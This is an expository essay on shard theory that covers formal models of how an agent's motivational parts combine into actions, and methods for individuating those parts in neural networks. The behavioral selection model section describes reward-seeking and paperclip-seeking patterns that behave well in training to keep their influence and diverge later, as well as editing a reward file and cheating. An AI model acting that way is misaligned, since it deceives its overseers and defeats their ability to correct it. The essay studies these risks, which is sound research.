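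The controllers are best understood as skills. "Go to blue" is more than a fixed movement, because it aims at an outcome and the network can reach blue from new positions and around new walls. But the network learned it by predicting other agents, much as a language model learns what a character in a story wants. The network has no standing tendency to go to blue and heads for whichever color the active controller selects. The routes in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network are also skills in this sense, although they came from reinforcement learning.

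The policy that chooses the codes is a better candidate for a motivation. Reward formed it, context affects its choices, and it makes the agent more likely to head for one color than another. But all its rewards came from completing one sequence, so it might be a single shard with no others to compete against.

The researchers partly created the separation between skill and motivation in this experiment by freezing the predictive network and the controllers, so reward could change only the policy that chose among the controllers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same reward can change both the computations that select a destination and those that find the way there. An agent rewarded for reaching blue might become more inclined to go there, better at getting there, or both, and we could not tell which from its success rate alone.

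## Mathematical models of how shards combine into an action

Pope and Turner gave no rule for combining shards' bids into an action, whereas the designer of a robot whose modules vote on what it does has to write a rule that turns the votes into one command. Lawrence Chan, who reviewed their theory in December 2022, found no precise definition of shards, no procedure for finding them, and no specific claims about what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids add up to an action. He recommended working out a formalism, even a toy one, to make the theory easier to explain and develop.

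A formalism would need a score that each shard gives to each action, a gate that determines how much each shard counts in a given context, and a rule for combining the scores. Each existing proposal supplies some of these.

### Bidding power

Garrett Baker, in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, proposes numbers that work like gates. Baker imagines an agent that moves between rooms and has two shards, one for eating donuts and one for being thin. Each shard's bidding power depends on the context:

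| Context | Donut-shard | Thinness-shard |
|---|---|---|
| Donut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Donut in an adjacent room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

As with Pope and Turner's "context", what counts is the agent's own model of the rooms.

Several contexts can apply at once, and Baker considers both adding and multiplying each shard's numbers for those contexts. Suppose there is a donut in the room, another next door, and a mirror on the wall. Adding gives the donut-shard 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 and the thinness-shard 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. Multiplying gives the donut-shard 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 and the thinness-shard 1 × 1 × 10 = 10. If a shard's chance of prevailing is its share of the total, the donut-shard prevails 57 percent of the time under addition and 83 percent under multiplication.

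It is also unclear how to count repeated objects. Baker suspects that each extra donut in a room adds less than the one before. A donut next door may also matter less if the room already has one, because it adds little information about which computations will earn reward.

Baker would try to answer these questions by experiment first. An agent would be placed in a grid of rooms with donuts and mirrors scattered at random, and it could move in four directions or eat. Eating a donut might give a reward of 1 immediately and −10 several steps later, while avoiding a room with a donut might give 0.5. Baker thinks it would be even better to find rewards that almost always produce a known set of shards, because researchers could then study how the shards combine without having to discover them.

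When a commenter asked how anyone could test such a model, Baker gave the example of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Researchers might propose one shard for going toward cheese and another for going to the upper right corner, with bids that depend on the distance to the cheese or the time since the start. The proposal would fail if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's moves, or if the function merely listed the agent's move in every situation.

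This condition is hard to meet because a good shard model should be much shorter than the list. If a room has ten features that can each be present or absent, Baker's scheme needs 20 numbers for two shards, one for each pairing of a feature with a shard, while the list needs 1,024 entries.

Baker also agreed with a suggestion that shards are supposed to be fairly farsighted maximizers of expected utility, which would stop people from inventing a shard for any behavior they see. The reflexes Pope and Turner describe don't meet that standard.

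### Following one shard or adding their scores

Baker's numbers determine how much each shard counts, but not what the agent then does. The toy model of the health-shard and the candy-shard, in which softmax gives the probability of following each one, comes from Chan. We can write it as a mixture:

mixture: π(a|s) = Σ_i w_i(s) π_i(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in context s, π_i(a|s) is the probability of that action if shard i alone were in control, and w_i(s) is the probability of following shard i. Chan's model fits Baker's multiplication rule. If bidding power is the exponential of a shard's logit, a donut that multiplies the power by 10 adds about 2.3 to the logit.

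Turner has described a different arrangement. He imagines an agent that starts on the left of a maze and has to find an exit somewhere in the right half. It may learn a component for going right, which raises the logits of actions that lead there. If the exit is red, it may also learn a component for going to red things. Both components act on the same logits, so their scores add:

sum: π(a|s) ∝ exp(Σ_i g_i(s) f_i(s,a))

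Shard i adds the score f_i(s,a) to the logit of action a when its gate g_i(s) is 1. The sign ∝ means we divide by the total over all actions, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose each of four moves starts with a logit of 0. One component adds 1 to the logit for going right, and the other adds 2 to the logit for moving toward any red square in view. With no red square in view, the agent goes right 48 percent of the time. With a red square to the right, this rises to 87 percent. With a red square to the left, the agent goes left 61 percent of the time and right 22 percent.

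The difference between the two rules is clearest when shards disagree about their favorite action but share a second choice. Suppose a person can eat a donut, refuse it, or compromise by splitting it with a friend. Their donut-shard and diet-shard give these scores:

| | Eat | Refuse | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut-shard | 2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Diet-shard | −2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 3 |

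We can first set both gates to 1 and give the shards equal weight in the mixture. We can then lower the donut-shard's gate to 0.2, as if someone had closed the box, and make the mixture weights proportional to the gates, at one sixth and five sixths. The probabilities, in percent, are:

| | Eat | Refuse | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut-shard alone | 62 | 1 | 37 |
| Diet-shard alone | 1 | 62 | 37 |
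| Mixture, equal weights | 31 | 31 | 37 |
| Sum, both gates at 1 | 5 | 5 | 91 |
| Mixture, donut-shard at one sixth | 11 | 51 | 37 |
| Sum, donut-shard's gate at 0.2 | 2 | 44 | 54 |

Under the sum, compromise wins easily because both shards favor it. Under the mixture, the person follows one shard or the other, and each would compromise only 37 percent of the time, so the weights don't affect how often the person compromises.

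More generally, a mixture never makes an action more likely than it would be under the shard that favors it most. If an experiment found that a person compromises 37 percent of the time when either shard is active alone and 91 percent of the time when both are active, it would show that the person isn't choosing between those two shards at random. It wouldn't prove that the scores add, however, since a third shard that favors compromise might become active during conflicts.

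The rules also differ in whether one shard can prevent an action on its own. Suppose the person is allergic to donuts, and the diet-shard's score for eating falls to −10. Under the sum, the person almost never eats the donut. Under the mixture with equal weights, they still eat it 31 percent of the time, because they follow the donut-shard half the time. This makes the mixture a poor model of deliberate choices, in which one serious reason against an action is often enough to rule it out. The mixture is more plausible for reflexes that need the same muscles, such as reaching for one of two toys.

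### When every shard does better

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study both rules. They treat each part of an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They call the mixture linear pooling and compare it to a random dictatorship, since chance determines which part gets its way. Their alternative, logarithmic pooling, multiplies the parts' probabilities:

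P(o) ∝ Π_i P_i(o)^β_i

P_i(o) is the probability that part i assigns to outcome o, and the weights β_i add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so this is the sum rule with gates that add up to 1. In the donut example, gates of one half would reduce the probability of compromise from 91 to 69 percent.

Whether gates have to add up to 1 affects what happens when shards agree. Two identical donut-shards, each with a gate of 1, would make the person eat the donut 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for one alone. If each had a gate of one half, together they would have the same effect as one donut-shard with a gate of 1.

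Lee and colleagues then ask when a part benefits from sharing control. They measure its welfare by the logarithm of the probability that it would itself give to the outcome, since most neural networks train to maximize a quantity of this kind. Part i does better in the group than alone if:

E_P[log P_i] > E_{P_i}[log P_i]

The left side is its average welfare when the group decides, and the right side is its average welfare when it decides by itself.

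One can prove that under a mixture, no part can do better than it would alone unless another does worse. The same is true under logarithmic pooling for two parts with different preferences if there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit all the parts. For example, suppose the donut-shard gives eating a score of 0, refusing −6 and compromise 1, while the diet-shard gives them −6, 0 and 1. Either shard alone would compromise 73 percent of the time. With gates of one half, they compromise 96 percent of the time, and each shard's expected score rises from 0.73 to 0.86. Each shard gains because the other makes less likely an option that both score below the compromise.

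With the scores in the earlier table, sharing control on these terms lowers both shards' expected scores from 1.77 to 1.04. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of parts, no choice of weights lets every part gain. A part can even gain while one of its own components loses. For example, a family-shard might do better by sharing control with a career-shard while one of its subshards does worse.

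These results give a definite meaning to the idea that shards form a coalition, which Millidge had found puzzling. But the measure of welfare assumes that a part wants an outcome exactly as much as it tends to produce it, so a strong reflex to scratch an itch would count as a strong desire to scratch.

The sum rule is also too permissive, because almost any network fits it. A network that ends in a softmax already adds up contributions to its logits. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different parts, and note that these parts need not correspond to circuits in the network.

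### How reward changes the balance

The two rules also imply different effects of reward. If we treat the gates as adjustable weights and apply REINFORCE to the sum, each gate changes as follows:

change in g_i = learning rate × reward × (f_i(a) − average f_i)

The average weights each action the agent might have taken by its probability. In the original donut example, it is 1.36 for both shards. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, eating the donut raises the donut-shard's gate by 0.06 and lowers the diet-shard's by 0.34. A rewarded compromise raises both gates by about 0.01.

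In the mixture, the shards' logits determine how often the agent follows each one. REINFORCE changes them according to how much of the responsibility for the action belongs to each shard:

change in logit_i = learning rate × reward × (w_i π_i(a) / π(a) − w_i)

In the mixture, eating the donut raises the donut-shard's logit by 0.05 and lowers the diet-shard's by the same amount. A rewarded compromise changes neither, because both shards were equally likely to produce it. Shards that often agree on a successful action can therefore grow stronger together under the sum, while in a mixture one shard can gain weight only if another loses it. In a real network, the scores would also change, which would make these effects harder to see.

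Lee and colleagues use a related argument to explain the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile character. If training increases the weight of a benevolent part while the model's overall behavior hardly changes, some opposing part must gain weight to compensate. The argument depends on behavior hardly changing, so it may not apply when training is meant to change behavior substantially.

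### Adding up predicted rewards

Engineers had used a version of the sum rule long before shard theory. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build one agent out of several subagents, each with its own reward function and its own learning process. Each subagent estimates a Q-value for every action, which is the total future reward it expects if the agent takes that action. A central arbitrator adds up the estimates and picks the action with the highest total:

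Q(s,a) = Σ_i Q_i(s,a)

This is the sum rule with Q-values as scores and every gate at 1, except that the arbitrator always takes the action with the highest total instead of choosing by softmax. Russell and Zimdars prefer this to letting each subagent recommend an action. In the donut example, one subagent would recommend eating and the other refusing, and the arbitrator would never receive the good scores that both gave the compromise. In other designs, such as the one in Humphrys (1995), *W-learning*, subagents still compete for control.

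How the subagents learn makes a difference. A method called Sarsa updates each Q-value using the action that the whole agent actually takes next. Another method, Q-learning, updates it using the action the subagent itself would like best:

Sarsa: target for Q_i(s,a) = r_i + γ Q_i(s′,a′)

Q-learning: target for Q_i(s,a) = r_i + γ max over b of Q_i(s′,b)

Here r_i is the subagent's reward, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the agent's next action. Russell and Zimdars show that the whole agent reaches the best possible policy with Sarsa but not with Q-learning. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the underlying mistake the "illusion of control", because a subagent's value estimates assume that the agent's later actions will be the best ones for that subagent.

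Suppose a child stands between a juice pouch on the left and a friendly adult on the right. Going left gives the juice-subagent a reward of 1, going right gives the social subagent a reward of 1, and either choice ends the episode. She can also wait. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, Q-learning leads each subagent to value waiting at 0.9, because each expects to choose the next step. The subagents' values for waiting add up to 1.8, compared with 1 for going either way, so the child waits forever. With Sarsa, the subagents learn that waiting leads to more waiting and no reward, so the child goes left or right.

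Shards could make a similar mistake if each one judged a plan as if it would control what the child did next. A shard that had learned only from what the child actually did would be less likely to make this mistake.

In Q-decomposition, unlike in shard theory, a designer chooses the subagents and gives each one a separate reward. The subagents also estimate future reward, whereas Pope and Turner expect most shards to steer toward things such as juice. An estimate of future reward can still guide an agent toward juice, so the formula could describe the agent's choices without describing what its shards represent.

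### One learner or several

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared an agent of this type with a single learner. They simulated an animal with four needs on a grid where each need had its own resource, concentrated in a different place. The level of each need started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step, and had a target of 5. The animal could see only the nine squares around it and had 30,000 steps to learn.

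The single learner's reward was the reduction in its combined distance from all four targets. The modular agent had a separate Q-learner for each need, rewarded only for that need, and added their Q-values together. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable weights.

The single learner did better when it started with a longer period of random moves, up to 10,000 steps in the experiment. The modular agent matched or beat it with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modular agent explores as a side effect of having several modules, because whichever module has the most influence at a given moment leads the agent to states the other modules wouldn't have chosen. They trained the modules by Q-learning, which doesn't guarantee the best overall policy for a modular agent, but the agent still did well.

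Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent was hardly affected.

Part of this difference may come from the reward formula. The single learner's combined distance was:

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

Here d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from their targets. If one level is off by 1 and the others are on target, correcting it earns a reward of 1. But if the fourth level is stuck 15 above its target, the same correction earns only about 0.002. In the modular agent, the correction still earns 1. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of separate rewards at least as much as the advantage of separate networks.

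*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) later extended the comparison to a range of environments. The modular agents again explored without added randomness. They also coped with changes in the environment and continued to meet their needs as the number of needs grew.

These results show why it could be useful for an agent to have several separate motivations. But Dulberg and colleagues gave the modular agent its modules from the start, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces separate motivations.

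### Bids on plans

The shards described so far score actions directly, but Pope and Turner's more sophisticated shards influence a planner. In Chan's example, a juice-shard might bring up a memory of drinking juice because doing so has led to plans involving juice in the past. If the shard has never drawn the planner's attention to a juice pouch, we should not expect it to do so now.

A planner considers only some of the possible plans, so a shard can influence which plans come to mind as well as how they score. Suppose both gates in the donut example are 1, but the person thinks of the compromise, splitting the donut, only half the time. The probability that they compromise then falls from 91 to 45 percent. If a friendship-shard makes them think of it 90 percent of the time, the probability rises to 82 percent, though no score has changed. An experimenter could distinguish this effect from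 a change in scores by suggesting the compromise aloud. If the friendship-shard only brings the idea to mind, it should make no difference once the idea has been suggested.

The gates may also change while a plan is under way. After a large lunch, a person's donut-shard may have a gate of 0.2, which rises to 1 when they smell donuts. If they can only eat or refuse, the sum rule gives a 4 percent chance of eating with the lower gate and a 50 percent chance with the higher one. A planner that assumes the gates will stay as they are would therefore predict little risk in walking home past the bakery. If the planner can predict the change, the diet-shard can bid for another route, like the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. A full model has to specify whether the planner uses the current gates or the predicted ones.

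Planning also makes the mixture rule more plausible. Suppose a child is five steps from some juice and five steps from an adult in the opposite direction. If she chose a shard at random at every step, she would walk straight to the juice only about 3 percent of the time. If she chose once and carried out the whole plan, she would do so half the time. Chan imagines a baby who switches back and forth between an interesting adult and a bottle of juice, which resembles choosing a shard at every step. An older child who has learned to stick to a plan would behave more steadily even with the same shards.

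### The behavioral selection model

These models describe how a given set of shards acts. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) instead try to predict which influences training will produce. They use "cognitive pattern" to mean a computation in an AI that influences its actions, possibly only in certain contexts. One of their examples, taken from Turner, is a circuit that makes a robot grab trash when it detects trash near the center of its view.

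A cognitive pattern closely resembles a shard, but it doesn't have to come from reinforcement. It could exist in a language model that has only learned to predict text. The definition is therefore closer to Udell's than to Pope and Turner's.

The model consists of a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For an AI that learns to write code, a simplified version is:

actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence after training → long-term outcomes

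Reward leads to influence because reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that favored the rewarded actions. To predict how well a pattern will do, Mallen and Shlegeris work out which actions it would favor, then follow the graph's arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence. If the pattern seeks a particular thing, finding that thing on the graph is often enough.

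A pattern that seeks only to pass correct tests does fairly well, but it loses some reward if a test is wrong or the grader prefers something else. A pattern that seeks reward itself loses none, and neither does one that wants to fill the world with paperclips in the long run, provided it realizes that it must first earn reward to keep its influence.

Training's effect on a pattern can also depend on how the pattern achieves its goal. Suppose the goal is a high number in the file that records past rewards. Training strengthens the pattern if it gets that number by passing tests, but not if it edits the file without changing the reward that the training program uses.

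Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a "kludge", a set of motivations that together earn the maximum reward. One might be to pass tests and another to please the grader, and some might be active only in certain contexts. A kludge is closer to a collection of shards than the other outcomes they consider.

Their main reason to doubt that training will produce very fragmented motivations is that new kinds of task favor a general motivation over special-purpose ones, which resembles Chan's argument about broad training. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model from March 2026, supports this argument. In it, reward-seeking that is rare at first can dominate after training on sufficiently diverse tasks. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one motivation for each kind could be enough. Special-purpose habits may also be faster than reasoning about reward.

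Mallen returned to the model in 2026 to stress that behavior in training may not show which of these outcomes has occurred. The reward-seeker, the paperclip-seeker and an ideal kludge would all behave in the same highly rewarded way in training, then differ later when their goals no longer favored the same actions.

Mallen and Shlegeris suggest one way to measure a pattern's influence in a given context, which is to remove the pattern and see how much the probabilities of the actions change:

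influence = KL(policy without the pattern ‖ policy with it)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are the same. In the donut example under the sum rule, the donut-shard's influence is 1.26 when its gate is 1 and 0.06 when its gate is 0.2, so a fivefold reduction in the gate reduces the influence about twentyfold. The influence measure could miss an important pattern that has a backup, because removing the pattern would change little if another took over.

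The formula leaves open what it means to remove a pattern. Researchers could set some weights to zero or erase a direction in the network's activations, but Mallen and Shlegeris say these operations may not correspond to anything meaningful. They also describe motivations as voting for actions but don't specify how the votes combine. A motivation in their sense can fit any behavior, as can a utility function defined over complete histories. They accept this flexibility as useful because it lets one model cover both goals and reflexes.

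The model also rates a pattern by its consequences, so it would rate a highly rewarded way of cheating highly even if an early penalty for a cruder method had discouraged the AI from trying it. Turner's reply to Chan, that a trick has no effect on training if the agent never tries it, applies here too. Mallen and Shlegeris think this kind of dependence on history is somewhat plausible and would make their model much less useful. The model also leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motivations, which Mallen wrote in 2026 might turn out to be the main cause of the motivations an AI ends up with.

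## What makes a set of computations one shard

None of the definitions of a shard specifies where it ends, though the earlier sections treated the child's juice-shard as one thing. She might have one shard for drinking juice at home and another for ordering it in cafés, or both might belong to a larger shard for sweet things. If she switches from apple juice to orange juice, she may have kept her old shard or acquired a new one. Two networks that learn from the same rewards but start from different random weights may both seek juice using quite different circuits. Philosophers call this a problem of individuation, meaning a problem about what makes something one thing rather than several and what makes it the same thing on two occasions. Until someone solves it for shards, a claim such as "this agent has five shards" has no definite meaning.

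### Why behavior can't settle it

Suppose two shards contribute scores f₁ and f₂, which add up to an action's logit. Then for any function h of the context and the action:

f₁(s,a) + f₂(s,a) = [f₁(s,a) + h(s,a)] + [f₂(s,a) − h(s,a)]

The two sides give every action the same logit and therefore the same probability. For example, a child may go to the kitchen for juice or stay with her father. Here are three ways to divide the same logits between two parts:

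| Split | Part 1: kitchen | Part 1: stay | Part 2: kitchen | Part 2: stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h = −3 for kitchen, 0 for stay | −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| h = −2 for kitchen, 0 for stay | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The totals are always 2 for the kitchen and 1 for staying, so the child goes to the kitchen 73 percent of the time. In the original split, part 1 looks like a juice-shard and part 2 like a social shard. In the next row, each part favors the other option. In the last row, part 1 does nothing, so the child has only one shard.

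Testing her in more situations doesn't help us choose between the splits, because h can be different in each situation. If she stays with her father after drinking her fill of juice, we can choose a new h for that situation and keep whichever split we like.

We can narrow the choice by assuming that each shard has fixed scores and that context changes only its gate, g. If there are enough possible actions, her behavior in many contexts then shows the smallest number of shards that could produce it. But it still doesn't show which shards they are, because:

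g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ = g₁(f₁ − f₂) + (g₁ + g₂)f₂

The right side describes a child with one shard that favors juice and opposes company, and another that favors company and becomes active whenever either of the original shards would. She behaves exactly as she would with the original shards. Psychologists face the same difficulty when they infer personality traits from questionnaires, since several sets of traits can fit the answers equally well.

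We might prefer the description that needs the fewest active shards in each context. Suppose she is sometimes thirsty and alone, and at other times with her father and not thirsty. The original description needs one active shard each time, and the alternative needs two when she is thirsty, so the original is better. But the result depends on which contexts we include. If juice is only ever available when her father is there, this description is the most economical:

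g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ = g₁(f₁ + f₂) + (g₂ − g₁)f₂

When both gates are at 1, it needs only one shard for juice and company together, while the original needs two. So a preference for fewer shards can merge two motivations that always occur together.

### Three ways of counting

Pope and Turner group computations by their reinforcement history. We could also group them by the outcome they seek or by the circuitry they share. These criteria can give different answers. Suppose every reward in the child's life so far has come from the taste of juice, and she now has three separate circuits. One sends her to the kitchen for juice when she is thirsty. Another makes her ask her father for juice when he is in the room. The third keeps her near her father, who often brings juice, and it now does so even when she doesn't want any. These circuits make up one shard if we group them by reinforcement history, two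 if we group them by outcome, and three if we group them by shared circuitry.

| Criterion | Number of shards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reinforcement history | 1 | All the rewards came from juice |
| Shared outcome | 2 | She seeks juice and her father's company |
| Shared circuitry | 3 | The circuits are separate |

Counting shards by their reinforcement history can give a higher number than counting circuits. If juice and praise have both strengthened a single circuit that takes someone to the kitchen, that circuit has two histories and would count as two shards.

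The history criterion needs a standard of similarity, which Pope and Turner don't provide. Rewards from apple juice and orange juice are similar in taste, but rewards from juice and cake at the same party may be more similar in the thoughts that were active. The criterion also allows one shard to have conflicting aims, as in the family-shard. It can also distinguish networks that behave identically, such as one trained by reward and a hand-built copy of it.

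Grouping computations by outcome treats networks with the same behavior alike, and it is the most useful criterion for predicting what an agent will do in a new situation. However, a simple reflex doesn't seek an outcome, and for other computations someone has to decide whether to describe the outcome as "juice" or more broadly as "sweet drinks". Circuitry matters most to a researcher who wants to remove a shard, since removing part of a network affects everything that uses that part. But it is a poor guide to whether two networks have the same shard, because reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output.

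### Shards as dense regions

Pope pictures a continuous distribution of computations inside a learner, each implementing some value, and calls the dense regions shards. He thinks it is a mistake to expect a fixed list of them. On this account, the juice-shard has no exact boundary, just as a mountain has none. Pope also denies that a value has one true form. Someone who thinks about honesty twice may describe it differently each time, and Pope compares the two descriptions to samples from a bell curve, none of which is the "true" sample.

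His argument starts from the three-layer network, which we can describe as one agent or three without changing its training. The same is true of any division of the weights into non-overlapping groups, so the training process itself doesn't favor one division over another.

Pope then imagines an extreme case in which training rewards only manipulating people, solving math problems and helping people. Each layer can handle only one of these tasks, and credit assignment is perfect, so a reward for one task changes only the layer responsible for it. Training can give a layer a value only by changing its weights. Rewards for math never change the layer that helps people, so that layer won't come to value math. The network's behavior is then a compromise between layers with different values.

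Real networks are much less cleanly divided than Pope's example. A transformer's layers work in sequence, so solving a math problem normally uses all of them, and the reward changes all of them. Pope accepts that specialization is looser and credit assignment noisier in real networks, which is why he ends up with a continuous distribution instead of three separate agents.

To measure density, we would need a measure of distance between computations, which Pope doesn't give. One option is to compare computations by the share of their past changes that came from each kind of reward. In Pope's extreme case, the computations would then sit at three separate points, whereas they would all sit at the same point if every reward changed every computation equally. But we could also measure distance by the outcomes that computations favor or the weights they share, so choosing a measure would raise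 the same disagreement over the three criteria.

The number of dense regions also depends on how finely we measure density. Suppose a child's computations form three groups of equal size. Juice was responsible for 10 percent of the past changes to each computation in the first group, 20 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third, and company was responsible for the rest. Statisticians often estimate density by replacing each data point with a bell curve and adding up the curves. If each curve has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the total has three peaks. At 10 percentage points it has two, because the first two groups merge, and at 40 it has only one. A group that stays separate over a wide range of widths is a better candidate for a shard than one that appears only when the curves are narrow, so the group at 80 percent is the best candidate here.

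### Drori's proposal

In 2025 Jacob Drori suggested a way to turn Pope and Turner's definition into a computer program. He says he chose some details fairly arbitrarily so he could code it quickly, and he limits the proposal to artificial networks because people seem more complicated.

Drori interprets the phrase "contextually activated computations" as directions in parameter space. If we write a network's weights as a list of numbers, a direction is another list of the same length, which specifies how much each weight changes relative to the others. He replaces "reinforcement events" with updates, the changes that reinforcement learning makes to the weights. Two updates are similar if they belong to the same cluster, and one update can belong to several clusters.

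To find the clusters, Drori would use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each of its inputs from a few building blocks. Researchers usually train these on a language model's activations, but Drori would train one on updates. If Δ_t is update number t, the autoencoder learns directions d_k such that:

Δ_t ≈ Σ_k c_{t,k} d_k, with most of the c_{t,k} equal to 0

The number c_{t,k} is the amount of direction k in update t. Each direction is a shard, and the updates that contain some of it are the similar reinforcement events that formed that shard.

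Suppose a network has only three weights. Rewards for juice change them in the proportions (1, 1, 0), and rewards for company in the proportions (0, 1, 1). An episode with both rewards might produce the sum of these updates, (1, 2, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild all three updates from the first two directions, so it would find two shards even though both involve the second weight. It would assign the mixed episode to both shards.

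This improves on the original definition because it combines history with circuitry and calculates similarity instead of leaving it to intuition. It still requires choices, such as how many directions to learn and how strongly to penalize using many at once.

Drori lists three obstacles. One is the memory needed to store the updates. For a language model with 7 billion weights, a single update takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 10,000 updates would need 140 terabytes. Drori suggests studying only some of the weights, or training the autoencoder during reinforcement learning and keeping only the most recent updates. A second obstacle is the size of the autoencoder, since 1,000 directions would contain 7 trillion numbers. The third is that it may be impossible to rebuild an update from a reasonably small number of directions, such as 100.

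To deal with the autoencoder's size, he points to a method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025). The method stores each direction in a compressed form. For each input, it calculates the gradient of the difference between the network's output and its output for another, randomly chosen input, so it doesn't use rewards. It then looks for a small set of directions that can rebuild these gradients. In a toy network that squeezes five features through two units, it found one direction for each feature, although the rebuilt gradients had an error of 19 percent. Moving the weights along a direction mainly affected inputs that contained its feature.

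Another difficulty is that the effect of an update depends on the weights it changes. The same direction might strengthen a reflex early in training and do something else later, when the surrounding weights are different. And if reinforcement learning strengthens a circuit that a language model already had, the direction describes the strengthening and not the circuit.

### Whether the updates are sparse

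Drori hoped that the third obstacle might not arise, partly because of a finding in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Mukherjee and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning with seven algorithms and found that between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights had not changed. Fine-tuning on example answers typically left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. In two cases, they repeated the reinforcement learning but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models did at least as well on the tests as the models from the first run, and more than 90 percent of their weights matched.

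Although only a small number of weights changed, the changes spanned many directions. They were spread over almost all the weight matrices, and their rank, the number of independent directions within a matrix, was over 99 percent of the maximum. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that is more than 4,000 directions. This doesn't rule out Drori's idea, because these figures describe the total change over training, and each update might still be simple.

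The sparsity may also be partly an effect of rounding. Models usually store their weights in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in the rounding, and the small learning rates typical of reinforcement learning produce many changes that small. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken* (2025), and most of the sparsity vanished. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that sparsity also declines as training continues.

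In a more important result for the history criterion, Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights but learned from different data, such as math or coding problems. In the layer they measured, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60 percent, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. They conclude that where the changes occur depends mainly on the starting network and very little on the data or the algorithm. If so, the location of a change is weak evidence of which rewards caused it.

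Drori's method could still distinguish the rewards, because two updates can change the same weights in different directions. But *Sparsity Curse* also finds that, unlike models fine-tuned on example answers, separately trained models don't converge on shared directions. So we probably couldn't identify the same shard in two networks by looking for the same direction in both.

### Splitting a network's weights into parts

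Drori's directions could also come from parameter decomposition, which divides a trained network's weights into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first such method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They reason that training creates a network's mechanisms by changing its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that activation-based methods can show what was active for a given input but don't yet provide a standard way to divide the network itself into reusable mechanisms.

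Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread over several layers. Removing the part of the weights that stores this fact should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise. They therefore look for parts that add up to the original weights, where each part is as simple as possible and each input needs as few parts as possible. This method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But each part took up as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only if the researchers guessed fairly accurately how many parts an input would need.

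In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made this cheaper by dividing each weight matrix W into simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

The list v_c determines what subcomponent c responds to, and u_c determines what it adds to the network's activations. For each input, small additional networks predict how important each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training tests these predictions by randomly weakening the subcomponents, with the less important ones weakened more, and checking that the output stays the same. The method succeeded on toy networks that had been too difficult for the earlier method. Bushnaq and colleagues already knew the mechanisms of these networks, so they could easily tell which subcomponents belonged together. They did not settle how to group subcomponents in an unfamiliar network, which is another form of the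 individuation problem.

In May 2026 a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire extended the method to a complete, though small, language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, minimize a weighted sum of five penalties:

- the error in the output when an optimizer chooses the most damaging way to weaken the unimportant subcomponents
- the error when the weakening is random
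- the total importance of the subcomponents for each input
- an extra penalty on subcomponents that are important for many inputs
- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents

The first penalty helps with the problem of adding h to one part and subtracting it from another. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would count as unimportant under a lenient test. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so both count as important under the stricter test. The third penalty then favors a division without the canceling pair.

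The language model had four layers and 67 million weights. The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were important for each token. In a separate comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This stability is good evidence that the number in use isn't just a product of the number available. With methods that decompose activations, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

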